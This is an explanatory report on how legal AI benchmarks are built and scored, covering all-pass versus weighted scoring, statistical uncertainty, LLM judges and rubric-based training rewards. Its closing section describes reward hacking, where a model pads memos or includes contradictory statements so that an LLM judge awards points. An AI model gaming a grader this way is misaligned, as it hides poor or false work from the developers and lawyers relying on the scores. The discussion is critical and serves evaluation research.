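A high LegalBench score does not mean that a model can do legal research. In Legal Research Bench, the model has to find the law itself. It can search the web, open web pages, search and read court opinions in the CourtListener database, and query documents it has saved. It has three hours to submit an answer. On the trailer question, Drozdov and colleagues counted between 19 and 174 tool calls per model, and the five models that answered perfectly made 37 to 45.

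Search tools account for much of a model's score. When Drozdov and colleagues removed them, the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. The average fall across 13 models was 22.5 points. The benchmark therefore measures a model together with its search tools, so a better database could raise scores without any change to the model.

Models that score almost the same on LegalBench can be far apart on Legal Research Bench:

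| Model | LegalBench, October 2026 | Legal Research Bench, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% | 49.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.40% | 20.67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.26% | 34.62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% | 55.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.57% | 43.75% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fifth on LegalBench but 67th on Legal Research Bench. However, five of LegalBench's top ten models are also in the top ten on Legal Research Bench.

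On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Drozdov and colleagues leaderboard with 55.77%. The best available score had risen by about 17 points in about nine months, from the 38.46% scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out at about the same time as Claude Sonnet 4.6, is 35 points because that model was far from the best of its time at this task. Newer models are not always better. GPT-6 Astra scores 39.42%, about the same as the older GPT-5.5 with 40.38%, although GPT-6 Astra uses less than half as many tokens.

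A ranking by accuracy also does not show progress on cost. Muse Spark 1.3 Max answered one fewer question correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but cost \$0.59 per question instead of \$8.74. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original paper, costs \$2.82 per question. GLM Legal now scores only two points less and costs \$0.05.

### The same answers under two scoring rules

Drozdov and colleagues gave every answer in their paper both a weighted and an all-pass score:

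| Model | Weighted score | All-pass score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.2% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 12.6% |

The best model fails most questions under all-pass scoring, and the worst passes less than a third as many as the best. Weighted scores make the models look fairly similar and close to solving the benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash differ by 0.2 points in weighted score and 9.2 points in all-pass score.

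The main reason is that small chances of error add up over a long rubric. If a model has the same chance, p, of meeting each of n criteria, and its errors are independent, it passes the whole task with probability pⁿ. Legal Research Bench has about nine criteria per question and Harvey's LAB about 57 per task:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 9 | Chance of meeting all 57 |
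|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 5% |
| 98% | 83% | 32% |
| 99% | 91% | 56% |

Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads a statute may miss four criteria at once, which leaves more of its other answers perfect, so real pass rates are usually higher than these, but the pattern is similar. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives results from a company's own version of LAB. Claude Opus 4.8 met 91.1% of the criteria and passed 7.5% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria, only 2.5 points more, but passed nearly twice as many tasks (14.2%).

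All-pass scoring can therefore make steady progress look sudden, while weighted scoring can make a model look nearly ready when most of its answers are incomplete. The better measure depends on whether someone will check the answer. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a takeover is not 80% useful, because the missing risks could surface after the deal closes. Their argument is convincing if nobody else checks the report, but a nearly complete draft may still save time if a lawyer is going to check it anyway.

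The kind of mistake also matters. In the paper, about 41% of failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. Most of the others missed only criteria that the attorneys had given less weight, although many of those criteria still required a particular statute or rule.

All-pass scores also depend on how many criteria lawyers write. Models passed 41.8% of questions with six criteria or fewer, but 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Questions with long rubrics may be harder, but the difference makes it risky to compare all-pass scores between benchmarks.

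### How large a lead has to be

Legal Research Bench has 413 questions: five public, 200 that companies can license and 208 private. The paper reports results on all 413, but the leaderboard uses only the private questions, so each is worth 0.48 points. Gemini 4 Carbon got 116 of the private questions right, and the next three models got 115 each.

A different set of 208 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

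**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.8% of the 208 questions. The standard error is √(0.558 × 0.442 / 208), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 63%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The private set would have to grow from 208 questions to 832. At four attorney-hours each, the extra 624 would take about 2,500 hours to write and review.

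Comparing two models question by question is more precise, because both answer the same questions. In the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and failed 39 that GPT-5.5 passed. They had the same result on the other 322. If the two models were equally good, each of the 91 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 17% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues ran this test on all 12 pairs of neighbours in their ranking and found that only two pairs differed at the conventional 5% level, so they recommend reading the ranking as a set of tiers.

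The same method shows roughly how large a lead on the current leaderboard must be to be convincing. If two leading models disagree on 22% of the questions, as those two did, they disagree on about 46 of the 208. The standard error of the difference is then √46, or nearly seven questions, so a convincing lead is about 13 questions, or 6.4 points. That is almost exactly Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5, which is in ninth place.

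Because Claude Fable 5 was available by June, the leaderboard is only borderline evidence that the best models improved at legal research between June and November. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 25 questions over Claude Opus 4.8 is much clearer.

Confirming a lead of half a point would take about 37,000 questions and nearly 150,000 attorney-hours. Benchmark builders are unlikely to pay for that, and few lawyers would care about such a small difference.

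Results for one area of law are even less certain. The private set has only 11 immigration questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by about nine percentage points. The top models on those questions each got six right. Each model in the paper answered each question only once, so the error estimates don't include how much its answers might vary between attempts.

### LAB's leaderboards

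LAB has had several leaderboards since its release in May 2026. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives Harvey's own first figures. Two outside testers have published newer figures, in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. All of these leaderboards use tasks that Harvey keeps private.

| Date | Tester | Best model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
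|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2026 | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not given |
| 7 July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, v1.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| 19 November 2026 | Vals AI, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

Mercor gives a similar top score of 27.4% on its own leaderboard.

The testers used different software, judges and rules, so the scores in the table do not reliably show a quadrupling in six months followed by a decline. Vals AI runs Harvey's software with some fixes and averages the verdicts of two LLM judges. Artificial Analysis uses its own software and three judges. Since version 1.1, it also gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

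That last rule changes the ranking considerably. Muse Spark 1.3 Max met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met fewer criteria (93.8%) but averaged just 0.06 material hallucinations per task and scored 15.0%. The original rubrics mostly checked whether an answer contained what it should, so they missed much of this difference.

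Combining scores from different versions of a benchmark can reverse the apparent trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2% in July and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 7.2% in December, but the December test was stricter.

Errors in the benchmark also caused some of the early failures. For version 1.1, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet and replaced a document that did not match its task. If each of the 17 was in a different task, no model could have passed more than 103 of the 120 tasks. Vals AI found that the judges could not see tracked changes in Word documents, although some criteria were about those changes.

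A safer way to measure progress is to compare two models on the same version of one leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Vals AI found that they passed 7.1% and 16.3% of tasks, and Artificial Analysis found 8.6% and 15.0%. The two testers rank many other models differently, but both found that this update roughly doubled the pass rate.

The standard error on Vals AI's top score is about four points because the score is based on only 120 private tasks. Using LAB's 1,749 public tasks would reduce it to about one point, but models may have trained on those tasks, which could inflate their scores. A larger private set would solve both problems, but lawyers would have to write it.

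### When law professors are the judges

Results graded by people can go out of date quickly. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools. The professors, who all taught from the same casebook, wrote questions that students might ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of these. Each professor answered some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, answered them too.

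The professors then saw pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and picked the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons, and the AI answers beat the professors' about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall. The professors also flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's.

Longer answers won more often, as in JudgmentBench. However, the AI answers won more often than a statistical model predicted from their length, structure, clarity and other features of style. Better content could explain the difference, although the statistical model may have left out some features of style.

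The professors made their comparisons in August 2025, and the paper appeared in May 2026. By then, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The comparisons probably account for little of the delay. At JudgmentBench's median of just under two minutes each, they would have taken about 93 hours in total, or six hours per professor. But testing each new model the same way would require the professors again, and their limited time had already restricted the study to two systems.

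Salinas and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, to rank newer models. The judge matched the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last.

The first of those results deserves more caution than the second. Salinas and colleagues could check the judge against professors only on answers from the professors and the two original systems, not on answers from newer models. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, is also much weaker than some of the models it ranked. Vals AI reports LegalBench scores of 77.8% for Maverick and 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

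The judge also ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Google stopped optimising its models for education. The judge may instead have underrated the newer model's answers, and only new human comparisons could show which explanation is right.

### What a comparison with lawyers shows

A model's score of 80% is easier to interpret alongside lawyers' scores on the same questions. In October 2025, Vals AI published a study in which lawyers and four AI products answered 210 legal research questions. LawNext reports that the lawyers were 71% accurate and the products were 79% to 81% accurate. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product, was as accurate as the three legal products but worse at citing suitable authorities.

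The AI products did better than the lawyers on 15 of the 21 question types. The lawyers tended to do better when a question required distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting authorities. Every model on Legal Research Bench also scores lower on such questions than on the rest.

If the accuracy figures are shares of questions answered correctly, the nine-point gap is about twice its standard error. That is reasonable evidence that the products beat these lawyers, but the differences between the products could easily be due to chance. The results for individual question types are also rough, because each type has only about ten questions.

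The meaning of the result depends on who the lawyers were and how they worked. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Cognia Law, an alternative legal service provider, supplied the lawyers for Vals AI's previous report. A specialist might do better than a lawyer from such a company, and either might do better with more time. In the October study, the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question. They did their research without AI, so the study does not show how AI compares with a lawyer who uses it.

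The selection of AI products was also incomplete. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication. Readers may learn little from the results about the tools that most law firms use.

Of the 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook, 16 agreed to take part. Those at the most prestigious schools were more likely to agree, so the sample was not random, and if anything this makes the AI's win more impressive. But the study covers only short answers in one subject, and a professor's preference for an answer does not show that students learn more from it.

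The Legal Research Bench and LAB leaderboards include no scores for lawyers, so it is unclear whether their top scores are above or below human level. A lawyer who had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would meet every criterion on about 63% of nine-criterion questions but only 5% of 57-criterion tasks. A model that passes 27% of LAB's tasks could already be doing better than a careful lawyer, or it could be doing worse, because nobody knows whether lawyers would meet 90% of the criteria or 99%.

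Finding out would take fairly little work. At 23 minutes each, 210 answers take about 80 hours, and unlike human grading, this work does not have to be repeated for every new model. LAB's tasks, however, would take much longer than 23 minutes each.

### New models and new tasks

LLM judges have removed most of the delay in testing new models. When Harvey corrected LAB's private tasks, Vals AI reran all 44 models on its leaderboard, and two LLM judges graded each of the 5,280 resulting pieces of legal work. At the 21 minutes per answer estimated earlier, two lawyers grading every piece would have needed about 3,700 hours in total. The leaderboard includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out the same month.

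The judges did not produce any new tasks, and LAB's private set still had 120 after the corrections. LegalBench is three years old, and testers still run new models on it even though it no longer separates the best ones.

LAB may also need new tasks sooner than its scores suggest. The best model on Vals AI's list misses 3.7% of the criteria. If a future model missed half as many, and its errors were similarly spread across tasks, its pass rate would rise to about 52%, roughly the square root of the current rate. Halving the errors again would bring it to about 72%. Flawed criteria and judges' mistakes would then matter more, as faulty tests do in coding evaluations, so lawyers would have to check for them as well as write harder tasks.

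## Can mathematics and coding scores stand in for legal ones?

Mathematics and coding scores probably separate strong models from weak ones, but they are a poor guide to which leading model is best at legal work. If they predicted legal ability well, a shortage of legal benchmarks would matter less, because developers usually publish mathematics and coding scores on the day they release a model, while scores on legal work arrive later.

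### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

Attempts to put different benchmarks on one scale provide some evidence that different abilities rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a method similar to item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts a model's score on a benchmark like this:

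**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, for example, have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 on the index should solve about 25% of them and a model at 150 about 72%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

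Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. The method assumes that one general ability drives all the scores, but a reasonable fit does not prove this. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of models.

Benchmark scores also seem to depend on more than one ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis, "Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness", which names a second component after Anthropic's Claude models.

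Law has almost no influence on the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Many test mathematics, programming or computer use, and none is specifically legal. A few include some law, such as MMLU, with its law exam questions, and GDPval, which includes lawyers' tasks among those of 44 occupations.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its general collection had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it added 34, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. It could do something similar for law, starting with LegalBench, Legal Research Bench and LAB. But a legal index built the same way could not show whether models improve more slowly in law than in mathematics, because Epoch AI scales each index to rise at the same pace as the general one.

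### Five leading models side by side

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for several leading models. The table sets some of them beside the results that Drozdov and colleagues list for Legal Research Bench. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | DeepSWE | Artificial Analysis index | Legal Research Bench |
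|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 73.7% | 63.1 | 55.29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 67.4% | 65.7 | 55.29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 69.9% | 62.1 | 49.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 72.7% | 60.9 | 48.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 74.1% | 61.2 | 39.42% |

The rank correlation with Legal Research Bench is −.55 for FrontierMath, −.56 for DeepSWE and .87 for the combined index. Among these models, those with better mathematics or coding scores tended to do worse at legal research, while the combined index ranked the models in close to the same order as Legal Research Bench.

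Five models are too few to prove much, since even a correlation of .9 would arise by chance more than 5% of the time. These models are also similar in overall strength, so small differences in score can change their order. Adding one weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash (36.6% on FrontierMath and 34.62% on Legal Research Bench), moves the mathematics correlation from −.55 to .13.

Even if GPT-6 Astra's successors get better at mathematics, their Tier 4 scores can barely rise, while their legal research scores can still rise a lot.

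### Why did GPT-6 Astra score below GPT-5.6 Sol?

Until November 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of that month. Yet it correctly answered 82 of the 208 private questions in Legal Research Bench, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 100.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 18 questions. In the benchmark's paper, Drozdov and colleagues found that neighbouring models disagreed on 12% to 27% of the questions. Even at 27%, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 questions, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

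Other models in the family also scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-6.1 Terra scores 25.96%, compared with 41.35% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-6 Luna scores 30.29%, compared with 36.54% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer family seems less suited to this benchmark, but weaker legal ability may not be the reason.

Epoch AI and OpenAI both use a model's best score across its reasoning-effort settings, whereas the main Legal Research Bench leaderboard gives one result per model. GPT-6 Astra used 1.5 million tokens per question and GPT-5.6 Sol used 7.5 million, so GPT-6 Astra might score higher if it used more. But Claude Fable 5 scored ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 1.1 million tokens, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra with nearly as many tokens.

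**Answer style.** OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to leave out context that a task does not need. A client may like a memo that skips an undisputed point, but the memo will fail a rubric that requires that point. Drozdov and colleagues found that models with longer answers tended to pass more questions (a correlation of about 0.7), but they think this mostly reflects the models' ability. GPT-5.5 came second in their paper with some of the shortest answers.

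Because the all-pass rule requires an answer to meet every criterion, a small difference in quality can produce a gap of this size. If each question has nine criteria and errors are independent, a model that meets 92.2% of criteria would pass about 48% of questions, and one that meets 90.2% would pass about 39%. If brevity explains the result, GPT-6 Astra's weighted score should be close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

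Both models had the same search tools, so the tools could explain the nine-point gap only if GPT-6 Astra used them less well. Few answers in the paper failed because of their links alone, and GPT-6 Astra's would have to fail that way much more often for links to account for most of the gap.

Two legal AI companies judged the model more favourably in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey's head of applied research called GPT-6 Astra a significant improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol for complex legal tasks. His comment is weak evidence because he gave no scores and OpenAI used the same comment in its launch announcement.

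On Legora's own benchmark of legal work, GPT-6 Astra improved on the previous model by about 3% on average, but by nearly 40% on a task that required checking the figures in draft accounts against 41 documents. The model found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a gap of £500,000. The biggest gain came on work with answers that are easy to check, which is where mathematics and coding scores should be most informative.

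### GDPval: judging lawyers and programmers by one method

Coding and legal benchmarks differ in both the work they test and how it is graded, so comparing their scores mixes the two differences. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grading all 44 occupations it covers, including lawyers and software developers, in the same way.

Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished work. OpenAI released a "gold" set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human's, without being told which was which.

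In the evaluation by Patwardhan and colleagues, a lawyer judges a legal brief and a developer judges software, without unit tests to speed up the developer's grading. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

Evaluating software is slow too when people grade the work. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take about 2,000 expert hours, including 45 for lawyers. The total may have been lower because experts sometimes ranked several pieces of work together.

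Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. OpenAI's models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The breakdown by occupation covers seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models already matched or outpaced experts on tasks that account for much of software developers' work. It suggests that models do best on well-defined projects whose full context fits in the prompt.

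These results are too old to describe current models and cover too few tasks to rank occupations reliably. Each occupation has only five gold tasks, so winning one more legal task raises a model's score by 20 percentage points. Grading the same five tasks more times would not fix this. Models are also compared with different professionals in each occupation, so they could look worse at law because the lawyers who wrote the tasks were unusually good.

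GDPval also leaves out much of what makes legal work hard. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean a model could do the whole job. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether to write a brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some context from the prompts, GPT-5 did worse.

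### Why models may really learn law more slowly

A program that scores a benchmark can also be used to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called a *reward*, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward that a program can calculate, such as whether code passes its unit tests, is a *verifiable reward*. With verifiable rewards, the model can practise millions of times without a person marking its work.

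Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed this idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). He observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet, but testing whether it is healthy takes years. Some legal drafting is more like the diet, because the parties may not find out whether a clause works until they have a dispute.

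Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help. Unit tests meet most of them, but legal memos do not:

| Wei's condition | Code with unit tests | Memo graded by lawyers | Memo graded by an LLM judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Mostly | Often not | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | No | Usually |
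| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Only with many lawyers | Yes |
| The score closely tracks quality | Usually, if the tests are sound | Moderately | Moderately |
| The score shows degrees of quality | If it counts the share of tests passed | Yes | Yes, with weighted scoring |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar point about how far a model can practise a task. Using human graders would make practice on legal work extremely expensive. If a model attempted each of 400 legal tasks 16 times in each of ten training rounds, it would produce 64,000 answers. At JudgmentBench's median of 4.73 minutes per rubric score, lawyers would need about 5,000 hours to grade each answer once.

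Wei's argument explains why models might improve faster at mathematics and coding, but part of his evidence is weak. He notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says that benchmarks that don't meet his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, researchers would mostly see progress on verifiable tasks even if models were improving just as fast at everything else.

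The best Legal Research Bench scores have risen, so models are improving at legal work too. Some skills that models learn from verifiable tasks, such as searching persistently and keeping track of a long argument, may also help with legal research.

### Turning rubrics into rewards

Wei acknowledges that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics contest, and a rubric does it for a legal memo. Once a lawyer has written the rubric, an LLM judge can score thousands of attempts, and the developer can use the scores as rewards.

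Yang and colleagues review research on this method. In one study, models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with a preference-based reward model. In another, on medicine and science, rubric rewards worked better than a judge's overall mark for each answer. So training does not need a perfect checker, and the gap between law and coding could narrow if developers had enough good rubrics.

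Much of this research assumes that a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as an expert's. Yang and colleagues question that assumption in fields such as law, where experts may dispute the reference answer itself. They also note that few studies have compared rubrics with preferences as training signals in expert fields, because researchers did not have both from the same experts.

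JudgmentBench's 2026 results on legal tasks suggest that rubric scores could be weak rewards for training. JudgmentBench did not train any models, but a reward has to separate better answers from worse ones, and the rubric scores barely did so. If a good memo and an excellent one get the same score, training on that score does not make the model more likely to produce the excellent one. Rubrics might work better early in training, when many answers still miss basic requirements.

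Pairwise comparisons did much better, but the lawyers' preferences depended heavily on length. A model trained on those preferences might learn to write longer memos sooner than it learned to write better ones.

### Learning to please the judge

A model in training can also find ways to raise its reward without improving its work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This can happen in programming when an incomplete fix passes the tests. An LLM judge gives the model more to exploit, because its scores can depend on wording as well as substance.

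If a judge checks memos on the trailer question one criterion at a time, a model could learn to mention every rule that might apply, because extra material loses no points and may satisfy a criterion. If a memo states in one place that the haulier must keep paying and in another that it may withhold payment, a judge looking only for the correct statement could still award the points.

Criteria that deduct points for false or contradictory statements would help, but lawyers cannot list every possible mistake. Training against rubrics that mainly reward content could produce a model that meets most criteria but also makes many false statements. Muse Spark 1.3 Max showed this pattern on LAB, although its results may have other causes.

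Benchmark scores are especially hard to trust if the developer trained the model with the same judge or on similar rubrics, because the score might rise as the model learns to produce what the judge scores highly. Using a different judge would reveal some of this, but judges can share weaknesses, so lawyers would also need to grade a fresh sample of the model's answers on tasks it was not trained on.
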